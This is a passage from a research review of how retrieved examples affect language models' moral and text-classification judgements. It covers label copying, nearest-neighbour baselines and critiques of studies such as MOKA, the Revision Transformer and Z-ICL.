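This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between moral and sentiment tasks. To get two categories, Liu and colleagues set loyalty/betrayal against the other four foundations combined in Social Chemistry, and care against four others in the Moral Integrity Corpus. Examples in a category that combines care, fairness, authority and sanctity have less in common than examples labelled "positive" or "negative". Disputed labels could also limit accuracy on new cases. Liu and colleagues argue that the tasks can't simply be too difficult,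 because BERT's training accuracy on rules of thumb came close to 100%. But neural networks can also memorise wrong labels, so this accuracy doesn't show that the labels were consistent.

Liu and colleagues then examined whether larger models rely on similar training cases. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters, to write a rule of thumb or a judgement for a situation. For each test case, they drew a sample of training cases and gave each one the score

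$$S=\cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{train}},\mathbf{h}_{\text{test}})\times P(y_{\text{train}}\mid x_{\text{train}})$$

The first factor is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the two situations. The second is the probability the model gives to the training case's own answer, which shows how well it learned that case. They split the sample into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half, then checked which half's training answers were more probable, on average, as answers to the test case. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the high-scoring half's answers were more probable.

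| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, rules of thumb | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| Social Chemistry, judgements | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, rules of thumb | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, judgements | 99.0% | 97.1% |

If the score had no relation to the model's predictions, the figures would be around 50%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by similarity. However, the second factor in the score could also explain the figures. A common judgement such as "it's wrong" may be probable for almost any situation, which would raise both its score and its probability for the test case, even if the two situations were not similar. The experiment would be more convincing if Liu and colleagues had also ranked the training cases by cosine similarity alone.

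Stating the moral foundation first helped Mistral on both datasets but helped Llama3 only on the Moral Integrity Corpus. For judgements in Social Chemistry, Mistral's overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.230 to 0.464 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, while Llama3's fell from 0.440 to 0.411. For judgements in the Moral Integrity Corpus, Llama3's rose from 0.109 to 0.254. In most settings, stating the foundation did not make the ten highest-scoring training cases more likely to share the test case's foundation. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models still generalise by meaning and wording, without grouping situations by moral content.

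The experiments did not involve retrieval, but MOKA's search also relies on similarity between a language model's embeddings, so it probably returns many scenarios with a different foundation from the input's. These examples may still be useful. Even for sentiment, which language models learn well, only about half of the ten highest-scoring cases shared the test case's label, which is what random selection would give with two equally common labels. A model can benefit from examples with mixed labels if it can tell which of them apply.

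## How retrieved examples change moral judgements

Retrieved examples usually bring a model's answers closer to the labels in the bank, but the effect varies widely in size. In one 2022 experiment, agreement rose by more than 20 percentage points. MOKA's scenario banks, when used without label masking, raised its F1 for identifying moral foundations in its own news data by less than 2 points.

### Examples added to a frozen model

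The simplest experiments leave the model's parameters unchanged, so only the added text can change its answers. *Revision Transformers* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) does this with T0, a relative of Flan-T5 that can attempt new tasks without further training. Its system, the Revision Transformer, stores moral questions and answers that a user can edit. When it receives a new question, it finds the closest stored entry and places that entry before the question.

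The test used the agreement part of the Norm Bank, where the model has to say whether a moral statement is right. The search compared entries by cosine similarity, using a separate embedding model, and added at most one entry, only if its similarity was above 0.875. A program from the Delphi project classified each written answer as agreement or disagreement, and accuracy is the share of answers that matched the Norm Bank's label.

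| Model | Entries in the store | Accuracy without the store | Accuracy with the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 398,468 | 63% | 86% |
| T0 | 29,825 | 63% | 86% |
| T0 | 32,912 | 63% | 91% |
| BLOOM, 3 billion parameters | 398,468 | 67% | 82% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 398,468 | 71% | 90% |

The largest store held all the training data, far more than a user could write by hand. To imitate a user's selection, Friedrich and colleagues kept only the entries that helped T0 answer a separate validation set correctly. This cut the store to 7.5% of its size, and accuracy stayed at 86%. They then looked at cases where the search had found nothing above the threshold, added about 3,000 entries from the validation set, and reached 91%. They call these steps user feedback, but they used the dataset's labels in place of real users throughout.

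With the full store of examples, the small version of BLOOM, an openly released language model, did better than the large version without retrieval. But T0 and BLOOM are old models, and a model from 2026 would probably score higher without retrieval and have less to gain from it.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with morality, because a retrieved entry also shows the model what an answer should look like. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that the model often gave the right justification after the wrong "yes" or "no". A person asked "Shouldn't you do this?" can say "No, you shouldn't", but the expected answer in the dataset is "Yes, you shouldn't". An example in the dataset's style could fix this without changing the model's verdict. T0's wording did move closer to the dataset's. With the full store, its score on BLEU-3, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to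 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.65.

Friedrich and colleagues do not report two useful comparisons. Adding a random entry instead of the closest one would have shown how much of the gain came from the format. They could also have tested a program that returns the closest entry's answer without using a language model. If that had also scored 86%, T0 would have contributed nothing beyond looking up the answer.

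### Similar entries and reversed answers

The Revision Transformer was more accurate when the closest entry was more similar to the question. Yet raising the similarity threshold lowered its accuracy on the whole test set, because fewer questions got an entry at all. If $p$ is the share of questions that get an entry, then

$$A=p\,A_{\text{with}}+(1-p)\,A_{\text{without}}$$

where $A$ is the overall accuracy and the other two terms are the accuracies with and without an entry. With the store of 29,825 entries, about 5,000 of the 40,000 test questions got none. If T0 answered 63% of those correctly, as it did overall without the store, its accuracy on the other 35,000 was about 89%:

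$$A_{\text{with}}=\frac{0.86-0.125\times0.63}{0.875}\approx0.89$$

This makes the final result of 91% a little surprising. Even if the 3,000 new entries had covered all 5,000 remaining questions and raised accuracy on them to 89%, overall accuracy would have been 89%. Either T0 did worse than 63% on those questions before the entries were added, or the new entries also helped on other questions by replacing less similar ones.

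An entry very similar to the statement being judged can still have the wrong answer for it, because the agreement data includes pairs of near-identical statements with opposite labels. Since accuracy rose with similarity, T0 may have handled these pairs well, or the search may seldom have retrieved one statement of a pair for the other, but Friedrich and colleagues don't count these pairs.

They ask what would happen if someone reversed the answer in a stored entry, which would leave the entry just as similar to the question. They are concerned about malicious users and call for ways to detect them, but they report no test of reversed answers. Such a test would also have given evidence about label copying, and later studies of in-context learning ran similar tests.

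This system is partly meant to copy its entries. Someone who adds "Traveling by plane is bad for the environment" wants the model to take that position when asked about planes. Copying becomes a fault when the entry doesn't fit the question. Friedrich and colleagues illustrate this by giving T0 an entry saying that aircraft pollute the environment and asking it three questions. The entry changed T0's answers about whether aircraft pollute and whether they are bad for the environment, but made no real difference to its answer about the fastest way to New York, which was still to fly. The researchers suggest that the model itself can ignore an irrelevant entry. The New York result is weak evidence for this, because the entry contained no possible answer to that question for T0 to copy.

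### Accuracy on Reddit disputes

More recently, *Context is Key* (Boraske and Burns, 2025) used longer cases and a much stronger model, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. It gave GPT-4o about 50,000 disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each new dispute, the system retrieved the most relevant earlier posts, and GPT-4o used them one after another to refine its judgement, whereas MOKA processes all its examples at once.

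Boraske and Burns's retrieval system had an accuracy of 83% and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.469. The share of toxic responses fell from 22.53% to almost zero. The researchers say that retrieval did better than prompting GPT-4o directly, but their abstract gives no score for direct prompting, so we can't tell from it how large the improvement was.

The two scores look inconsistent because accuracy can be high when one verdict is much more common than the other. The Matthews correlation corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses unrelated to the correct answers. With two verdicts, it is

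$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FP\times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct answers of "at fault" and "not at fault", and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. Suppose that the forum blamed the person who posted in 200 of 1,000 disputes, and that a model answered like this:

| Forum's verdict | Model answers "at fault" | Model answers "not at fault" |
|---|---|---|
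| At fault | 115 | 85 |
| Not at fault | 85 | 715 |

The model is right in 830 cases, so its accuracy is 83%. Its Matthews correlation is

$$\frac{115\times715-85\times85}{\sqrt{200\times200\times800\times800}}=\frac{75{,}000}{160{,}000}\approx0.469$$

These invented counts reproduce both published scores. In them, the model misses 85 of the 200 people the forum blamed, and a program that always answered "not at fault" would be 80% accurate. The abstract doesn't give the real balance of verdicts, and other counts could produce the same scores. But if there were only two verdicts, they can't have been equally common, because an accuracy of 83% would then give a Matthews correlation of at least 0.66.

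Language models tend to be lenient, so their errors on posts where the poster is at fault are a particular concern. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, tested five models on 847 posts from the same forum and found them systematically more lenient than the human verdicts. If the forum usually sides with the poster, a lenient model can easily get high accuracy. Retrieving similar disputes in which the forum blamed the poster might correct the leniency. To test this, researchers would need to report how many of the posters at fault the model identifies with and without retrieval.

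### Retrieval and extra training in MOKA

MOKA's parameters do change, so its gains are harder to explain. The table gives F1 scores for plain Flan-T5 and for MOKA with each bank. These MOKA runs use neither label masking, which had mixed effects, nor the memory of moral words. The first two columns of scores are for choosing among the five foundations. The last is for choosing among the ten virtues and vices in the news data, where MOKA also names who acts and who is affected.

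| Bank | News, foundations | eMFD, foundations | News, virtues and vices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain Flan-T5) | 62.0 | 25.4 | 53.8 |
| Delphi, moral agreement | 62.5 | 30.0 | 55.9 |
| Delphi, moral judgement | 63.7 | 30.4 | 57.5 |
| ETHICS, deontology | 62.5 | 30.5 | 54.8 |
| ETHICS, justice | 62.5 | 30.4 | 54.7 |
| Social Chemistry, judgement | 63.6 | 30.0 | 55.4 |
| Social Chemistry, foundation | 62.2 | 32.4 | 56.5 |
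| Social Chemistry, morality | 62.7 | 30.0 | 56.3 |

Every bank improved on Flan-T5 in all three columns. The gains for foundations in the news data were small, from 0.2 to 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs but don't report how much the runs differed, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. RoBERTa-large, an encoder from 2019 with no moral training beyond the task, scored 63.6 on the same data, and only one bank scored higher.

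The gains on eMFD are larger, at 4.6 to 7.0 points, but the scores are still low. All seven banks beat RoBERTa-large's 28.7. A program that counted moral words from a dictionary scored 33.0, but it could name up to three foundations per event, which helps F1 on this test set. The set has 5,562 labels for 4,513 events, spread roughly evenly, so each of the five foundations applies to about a quarter of the events. Naming three at random would give a precision of about 25% and a recall of 60%, for an F1 of about 35. The extra guesses lowered the dictionary program's accuracy to only 52.0%, compared with 68.4% for Flan-T5. MOKA's banks raised accuracy to between 70.2% and 70.6%, so their higher F1 on eMFD probably comes from better predictions and not just from naming more foundations.

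We can't attribute this improvement to retrieval alone, because each version of MOKA in the table differs from plain Flan-T5 in two ways. Zhang and colleagues first pre-trained it on the bank's scenarios, then gave it three retrieved examples with every news passage. They report no version with only one of these changes.

Another part of their study suggests that the extra training matters. Before adding the objectives that train the word memory, they pre-trained Flan-T5 on dictionary sentences containing moral words. Without any retrieved scenarios, this pre-training raised F1 on the news data from 62.0 to 63.6, about the same gain as the best scenario bank gave. On eMFD, it raised F1 from 25.4 to 27.3, less than half the gain from any scenario bank. The banks therefore added something more on eMFD, either through their content in pre-training or through the examples in the input.

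The table also gives some evidence that MOKA's gains don't come mainly from copying labels. When the task is to choose a foundation, the labels in Social Chemistry's foundation bank are possible answers, so if copying were the main source, that bank should have done best on both datasets. It did best on eMFD but worst on the news data. For the ten virtues and vices, Delphi's moral judgement bank did better than the morality bank, even though only the morality bank's labels are possible answers.

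Zhang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model) five worked examples without extra training. Its F1 rose from 41.2 to 46.9 on the news data but fell from 31.9 to 30.5 on eMFD. Labelled examples alone can therefore help or hurt, at least with a model of that generation.

### Relevant and random entries

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, included a control that the earlier studies lacked. Their task resembles MOKA's, but it uses 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and "security: societal" (the safety and stability of society). The model has to name which of these values, if any, are expressed in a sentence from a news article or political manifesto.

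Their store contains concepts and no labelled examples. It has 58 short entries: 19 definitions of values, 25 guidelines for annotators and 14 comparisons between values. Under one guideline, annotators use "security: societal" for national defence but not for an individual's experience of danger. The search returns the two entries closest to the input.

Yeste and Rosso trained two sizes of the encoder DeBERTa-v3, with 184 million and 435 million parameters. They also tested three larger models without training them for the task: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and Mistral Large (123 billion). Each model read the sentence alone, the sentence with its neighbours, or the whole document up to a length limit. They report macro-F1, which gives all 19 values equal weight however rare they are.

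With early fusion, the retrieved entries raised every model's score at every input length, by 1.3 to 3.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain for the larger DeBERTa with whole documents was statistically reliable in only one of three training runs. For both sizes of DeBERTa, early fusion also scored higher than late fusion and cross-attention.

To find out why the retrieved entries helped, the researchers replaced both with entries drawn at random from the same store. Any gain from random entries must come from having some text about values in the input, and any further gain from the retrieved entries comes from their relevance. For DeBERTa, they repeated the whole training with random entries, because changing the entries only at test time would have given the model a kind of input it hadn't trained on.

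| Model and input | Macro-F1 with no entries | Gain from random entries | Further gain from relevant entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base, document | 28.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma, sentence | 19.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemma, sentence and neighbours | 19.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma, document | 18.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

DeBERTa improved almost as much with random entries as with relevant ones. Yeste and Rosso conclude that DeBERTa learned what the values mean by seeing the same 58 entries repeatedly in training. Gemma's improvement depended mostly on the entries being relevant. Its prompt already included a one-line definition of every value, so random entries added little.

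They describe this as a difference between trained encoders and large untrained models, but they ran the control on only one model of each kind. The two models' searches also differed, because Gemma's used the target sentence and DeBERTa's used the document text around it. DeBERTa would therefore often get the same entries for different sentences from the same article. It may have gained little from relevance partly because its entries were less relevant to the individual sentence.

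If the result for DeBERTa carried over to MOKA, which is also a fairly small model trained with retrieved text, random scenarios might help MOKA nearly as much as similar ones. The comparison is limited because MOKA's banks have between 18,164 and 400,000 scenarios, so it would seldom receive the same one repeatedly, though it would keep receiving the same few labels. A control with random scenarios would be easy to run on MOKA and more informative than trying another bank.

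A model that retrieves definitions can still copy from them. In one article, a minister argued that maintaining living standards requires immigration. Given only this sentence, DeBERTa chose "benevolence: caring". Given the full document and two entries about societal security, it correctly chose "security: societal". The same article also included a concession that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. Without retrieval, DeBERTa correctly labelled that sentence "conformity: rules", but with retrieval it wrongly added "security: societal". Yeste and Rosso explain that retrieved entries push the model towards whichever values they mention.

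Retrieval corrected DeBERTa-base's labels only slightly more often than it made correct labels wrong, so a modest average gain can hide many new errors. It changed the model's set of labels for 46.5% of sentences. Of the changed sets, 23% became exactly right, 20% stopped being right, and the rest were wrong before and after.

### Agreement with labels and moral competence

All of these experiments measure agreement with labels assigned by people, as does most research in the field. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds even if it differed from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues object that many moral questions have no single correct answer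 because reasonable people disagree about them.

A Reddit label doesn't show how much people disagreed about a post. According to *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024), a bot sets the verdict after 18 hours by copying it from the highest-scoring comment, so a dispute that nearly split the forum can get the same label as one where almost everybody agreed. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues compared models with the whole distribution of human judgements on 1,618 dilemmas, and found that the models reproduced those judgements only when consensus was high. This suggests testing whether retrieved examples with divided verdicts make a model less certain, which would require a bank that records how people's verdicts were divided rather than one label per scenario.

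Agreement with labels is better evidence of *steerability*, the ability to change a model's moral outlook at the time of use. Only 13 of the 69 papers tested this. The Revision Transformer's results are encouraging, since adding text was enough to bring a frozen model closer to a chosen set of values. But Friedrich and colleagues used only the Norm Bank, and they propose separate stores for different cultures as future work. A stronger test would replace the Norm Bank with a store from a community with different values, and check that the answers change where the two communities disagree and stay the same elsewhere.

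A correct verdict doesn't show whether the model weighed the case or copied a label. In about half of the surveyed papers, models were asked to justify their verdicts, but a model can produce a plausible justification for a verdict it copied.

Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that almost every test presents a case with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Competent moral judgement also requires noticing those facts among many irrelevant ones, an ability they call *moral sensitivity*. Judging the Norm Bank's short statements requires very little of this ability. MOKA's foundation task also makes this easier, because the model is told which event to classify.

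Zhang and colleagues included one task closer to moral sensitivity, in which the model has to find the unmarked moral events in a sentence. Plain Flan-T5 scored 46.2, and MOKA with the seven banks scored between 46.1 and 47.1. The retrieved examples and accompanying training helped much less with finding moral events than with labelling them on eMFD.

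## How strongly language models copy labels in their input

Most tests of label copying in finished models use product reviews, customer requests, political texts or made-up words rather than moral judgements, so they are only indirect evidence about models that read moral examples. These tests also use models much weaker than the strongest of 2026.

Two results from 2022 seem to conflict. In one study, giving the examples random labels barely lowered the models' scores. In the other, models followed the label of a very similar example even when that label was wrong. The results probably differ because the studies chose their examples differently.

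### Random examples and similar examples

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions. It compared prompts with no examples, prompts with 16 correctly labelled examples drawn at random from the dataset's training data, and prompts with the same examples but with labels picked at random from the possible answers.

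Random labels lowered scores by 5 points or less for nearly all models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Some models did well even when every label was wrong, including MetaICL, which kept 92% of the improvement that examples brought in classification. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was less robust and lost nearly 10% in classification.

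Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually reduced it by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the researchers used the models in the ordinary way. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show a model what kind of text it will be given and which answers are possible. The model can already recognise a negative review, so it doesn't need to learn this from the examples.

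MetaICL is especially relevant to MOKA because it is about the same size as Flan-T5-large and was also trained with labelled examples in its input. It lost less than 1 point when the examples had random labels, which suggests that this kind of training can lead a model to ignore the link between an example and its label.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-J on three sets of reviews, and also tried retrieving the examples most similar to each test review. Correct and random labels again gave similar scores when the examples were drawn at random, but random labels gave much worse scores than correct ones when the examples were chosen for similarity.

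In one illustration, the test review says a media player may be "really cool" but isn't worth the price. One of the three retrieved reviews says the player "is not worth any price". The model answered "great" when that retrieved review was labelled "great", and "terrible" when it was labelled "terrible".

Lyu and colleagues measured the effect by putting an exact copy of the test review among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label. They used GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the label on the copy.

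| Model | Copy has the right label | Copy has the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 94.2% | 81.7% |

There were only two possible labels, so a model that followed the wrong label gave the wrong answer. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 90.8% with a correctly labelled copy to 26.1% with a wrongly labelled one. If the test reviews were the same in both conditions, the label on one example changed at least 64.7% of GPT-J's answers.

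These figures may overstate how much models copy in normal use, because the researchers measured how probable the review was after each label and chose the label that made it most probable. The usual method is to choose the label that is most probable after the review. Language models are good at continuing a passage that has already appeared in the prompt, so an exact copy of the review could have an unusually large influence on these results.

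The experiment also can't show whether a model compares examples carefully, because even a careful comparison of the input with an exact copy gives no reason to reject the copy's label. A model could reject that label only by relying on its own reading of the review. The media player example is closer to the problem with moral examples, because the two reviews differ and the model has to determine whether the difference should change the label.

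### Why similarity matters

Attention offers a simple explanation for the two results. Suppose a model gives equal weight to 16 examples, each randomly assigned one of two labels. About eight examples will have each label, so the labels mostly cancel out. Now suppose one example is so similar to the input that it gets half the total weight. The other 15 share the remaining half, so even if they all had the opposite label, they would only tie with it. Real models combine many layers of attention, but the same thing could happen in them.

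Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau found further evidence for this in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023). They tested models on three collections of user requests, where the task is to identify what the user wants, and on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled with emotions. They retrieved the most similar examples and then shuffled the labels among them. Shuffling hurt performance on all four datasets, and more so for larger models. On the user requests, the drop grew with the number of examples.

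Similarity doesn't explain everything, though. Milios and colleagues also replaced the retrieved examples with less similar ones that had the same labels. This lowered accuracy on the one set of user requests where they tried it, but made almost no difference on GoEmotions. Correct labels therefore mattered for emotions even though close similarity didn't. How well a model already knows the task probably matters too. Most models can tell good reviews from bad ones without examples, but their prior knowledge helps less when they must choose among dozens of narrow categories.

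In a moral bank, retrieval increases the risk of copying by choosing the most similar scenarios. Random examples would reduce this risk, but they would also be less relevant. Lyu and colleagues looked for a compromise. Their system, Z-ICL, has no labelled data. It retrieves sentences from ordinary text and gives them random labels, so any copying is harmful. They made two changes to reduce it:

- **Neighbouring sentences.** The system finds the sentences most similar to the input, but uses the sentences next to them in the original text. These are usually about the same subject without being so close to the input.
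- **Synonyms as labels.** The examples use "good" and "bad", but the model has to answer "great" or "terrible".

GPT-J averaged 61.0 on six datasets without examples and 58.5 when given the most similar sentences with ordinary labels. Both changes together raised the average to 65.8, close to the 67.9 it reached with real labelled examples. Synonyms of the answer words worked best as labels, but even random words worked better than the answer words themselves.

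The researchers also switched off the *attention heads* most responsible for copying. Attention heads are the separate sets of attention weights that each layer of the model computes in parallel. Switching these heads off improved performance with every retrieval method, and helped most when the examples were the most similar sentences. It helped much less when the labels were synonyms, as we would expect if synonyms had already reduced copying.

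Only the synonyms would be easy to use with a moral bank, since its scenarios aren't part of a continuous text. A developer could store "unethical" in place of "morally wrong". MOKA already does something similar when a bank's labels are verdicts and the answers are moral foundations. But Z-ICL's labels are random, so it loses nothing by weakening their influence, while the labels in a moral bank are usually informative. Synonyms might prevent some bad copying but also make good examples less useful.

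### Copying an example or applying a rule

In the made-up-word test that Yang and colleagues ran on 17 models, each prompt defines endings for four properties and shows three of the four ways to combine them. The model has to work out the fourth combination for a new word. A simplified prompt looks like this:

| Line in the prompt | What it shows |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | "small" adds -il |
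| big trum = trum-or | "big" adds -or |
| one fen = fen-um | "one" adds -um |
| many pab = pab-nak | "many" adds -nak |
| small one gib = gib-il-um | a combination |
| small many vok = vok-il-nak | a combination |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | the closest combination |
| big many wug = ? | the question |

Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the last ending from the closest combination gives "wug-or-um". If $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to the copied answer and $p_r$ is the probability it gives to the correct one, the preference for copying is

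$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r}$$

Of the 17 models, six scored at least 0.70, eight scored at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Five of the six copying models belong to Pythia, a family of research models from 2023. The sixth is a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Outside the Pythia family, every model with at least 3 billion parameters preferred the correct answer. The finding that about a third of the models copy therefore reflects Pythia more than recent models in general. Size alone doesn't explain the copying, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 0.80 and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.09.

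Deleting the closest combination from the prompt confirmed that this combination caused the copying. Before the deletion, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters typically assigned the copied answer about seven times the probability of the correct one. Afterward, it assigned the correct answer about four times the probability of the copied one. The deletion had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, which already assigned the correct answer a much higher probability.

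Some models may copy because they can't construct the right answer. The Pythia models responded to the requested property when the resulting combination already appeared in the prompt, but they rarely produced a new one. A moral classifier doesn't have this problem, because it chooses from a short list of familiar labels. But it has to decide which features of a scenario matter, whereas the made-up words come with explicit rules.

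Yang and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training. The most successful used artificial documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. These documents made up only 3% of the training text for SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, but the model's preference for copying fell from 0.82 to almost zero within 50 million tokens. By then it wrote the correct form in 56% of cases without being given options, and by the end of training it almost always did.

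The same model kept copying even after training on ordinary passages that defined a term and later used it. To block the copying in a smaller version of SmolLM2, the researchers penalised ten attention heads for attending to the closest ending. The heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

Another experiment trained SmolLM2-1.7B on short exercises that define a label or rule and ask a question that can only be answered using that definition. The model then classified text with made-up labels more accurately than it did after training on the original documents behind the exercises, by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three datasets. But it copied as much as before on the word-ending test. Practice with one kind of rule did not carry over to another, so training a model to combine word endings may not improve how it compares moral cases.

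### The nearest-neighbour baseline

A high score with retrieved examples could come mostly from the search. The *nearest-neighbour baseline* tests this by returning the label of the closest stored example, without using a language model to answer. If $\ell_{(1)}$ is the label of the closest example, the baseline's answer is

$$\hat{y}=\ell_{(1)}$$

A common variant takes a majority vote among the labels of the K closest examples. Both versions copy labels by design, so their scores measure how well copying alone performs with a given example bank and search method.

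Milios and colleagues included this baseline in their tests on user requests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the bank had ten examples per label. The language models, OPT and LLaMA 2, received 20 retrieved examples.

| Dataset | Label of the closest example | OPT, 13 billion parameters | LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 90.6 |
| HWU64 | 75.5 | 83.6 | 89.8 |
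| CLINC150 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 97.1 |

On BANKING77, OPT with retrieval scored 85.7%, only 0.3 points better than copying the label of the closest example. LLaMA 2 improved on this baseline by more than OPT did on all three datasets. On GoEmotions, the baseline's F1 was only 11.0, compared with 37.8 for LLaMA 2. Similar wording doesn't predict emotion well, and it may not predict moral foundations well either.

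Every study of retrieval should report this baseline. Without it, readers can't tell what the language model contributed, as is the case with the Revision Transformer. For MOKA's foundation task, the baseline would be easiest to run with Social Chemistry's foundation bank.

Matching the baseline's score doesn't prove that a model copies the labels. If both are right on 80 of 100 inputs, they might fail on the same 20 or on 20 different ones. Researchers also need to compare individual answers and test how changing the labels affects them.

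### How much the neighbours' labels contribute

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, combined a nearest-neighbour vote with changes to the labels. Their models classified sentences from party manifestos, news reports of protests in the United States and reports of political violence in Pakistan. Prompts could include a codebook, which defines each category, and 8 to 20 labelled examples. Every language model in this table of weighted F1 scores has the codebook.

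| Model and texts | No examples | Random examples | Closest examples | Vote without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 40.4 | 39.6 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B, protests | 65.8 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B, violence | 54.8 | 63.5 | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, manifestos | 48.5 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, protests | 65.2 | 61.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
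| Llama-3.3-70B, violence | 70.4 | 73.2 | 80.6 | 76.0 |

Random examples always did worse than the closest ones, so relevance matters. But on the reports of violence, random examples still did better than none, by 8.7 points for Mistral and 2.8 for Llama, so part of the gain there came from seeing any labelled examples at all.

For Mistral, the vote accounts for most of the remaining improvement. Retrieval raised Mistral's score on manifestos by 14.7 points. The vote alone scored 11.1 points higher than Mistral without examples, which is about 75% of that gain. On the reports of violence, the vote alone achieved about 93% of the gain. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the neighbours' labels supply much of the useful information.

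Their evidence is weaker for Llama, the larger model. The same calculation gives about 35% on manifestos and 55% on reports of violence. Llama did better than Mistral without examples, so there was less for the vote to explain, and Llama also improved more on the vote's results. On protests, retrieval lowered Llama's score slightly.

The language models were most useful when the retrieved labels disagreed. For manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had nearly equal support, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for choosing the label with the most support. When all the retrieved labels agreed, Mistral was right 83.1% of the time and would have reached 93.8% by copying them.

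Retrieval often missed the correct label for rare categories. In the rarest third of manifesto categories, the correct label appeared among the retrieved examples for only 66% of sentences. For one kind of protest, it appeared only 12% of the time. A model that copies labels can't give one that wasn't retrieved, so it could also miss a rare moral foundation such as sanctity/degradation.

Mishra and colleagues then swapped two common labels in the examples, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and left the texts unchanged. The table shows how often a model switched to the other label in cases where it had originally chosen one of the two.

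| Labels exchanged | Mistral, examples only | Mistral, with codebook | Llama, examples only | Llama, with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and environmentalism (manifestos) | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |
| Protest and rally | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Assassination and terrorism | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |

This is stronger evidence than the vote because only the example labels changed. With examples alone, Llama followed the exchanged labels more often than Mistral did. Adding the codebook made Llama much less likely to follow them on manifestos and protests, but helped little on the reports of violence. The codebook also listed the valid labels, so its definitions may not account for all of the improvement.

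Still, it can be reasonable for a model to follow exchanged labels. When every example of an assassination is labelled "terrorism", the model could infer that the researcher is using the word differently. The experiment shows how much the labels influence a model, but not whether it would follow one mislabelled example among correct ones.

Definitions alone had little effect on how Mistral used labels. When Mishra and colleagues attached every definition to a different label but left the examples unchanged, Mistral scored only 2.1 to 2.5 against the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised its scores to between 48.5 and 70.4. Even without examples, Mistral usually kept to the original meaning of label names such as "rally". Someone who changes the definition of "fairness" in a bank of moral examples should therefore update the labelled cases too, or the model may keep using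 the old meaning.

### When following a retrieved label is right

Developers sometimes want a system to copy labels. Wiseman and Stratos (2019), in *Label-Agnostic Sequence Labeling by Copying Nearest Neighbors*, built a system that labels each word in a sentence, for example as a noun or a verb, only by copying labels from similar words in retrieved sentences. On standard tests it scored within a point of a version of BERT trained to predict the labels directly.

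The copying system did much better than BERT when the set of labels changed. Wiseman and Stratos trained both systems on broad grammatical categories and then tested them on finer ones without retraining. The copying system was right 97.0% of the time and BERT 59.9%. The copying system only needed stored sentences with the new labels. But its accuracy fell to 87.1% when its embeddings weren't trained for the task, and MOKA's search doesn't include that training.

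The same flexibility is attractive for moral questions, because communities could change a system's values by editing its examples. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues propose AI systems that reason from precedents, arguing that broad principles often don't settle how to act in a particular situation. They compare their approach to common law, where principles emerge from decisions in individual cases. Experts would identify the features that matter, a language model would write variations of each case, and members of the public would judge them. The paper doesn't test whether a model uses the cases well.

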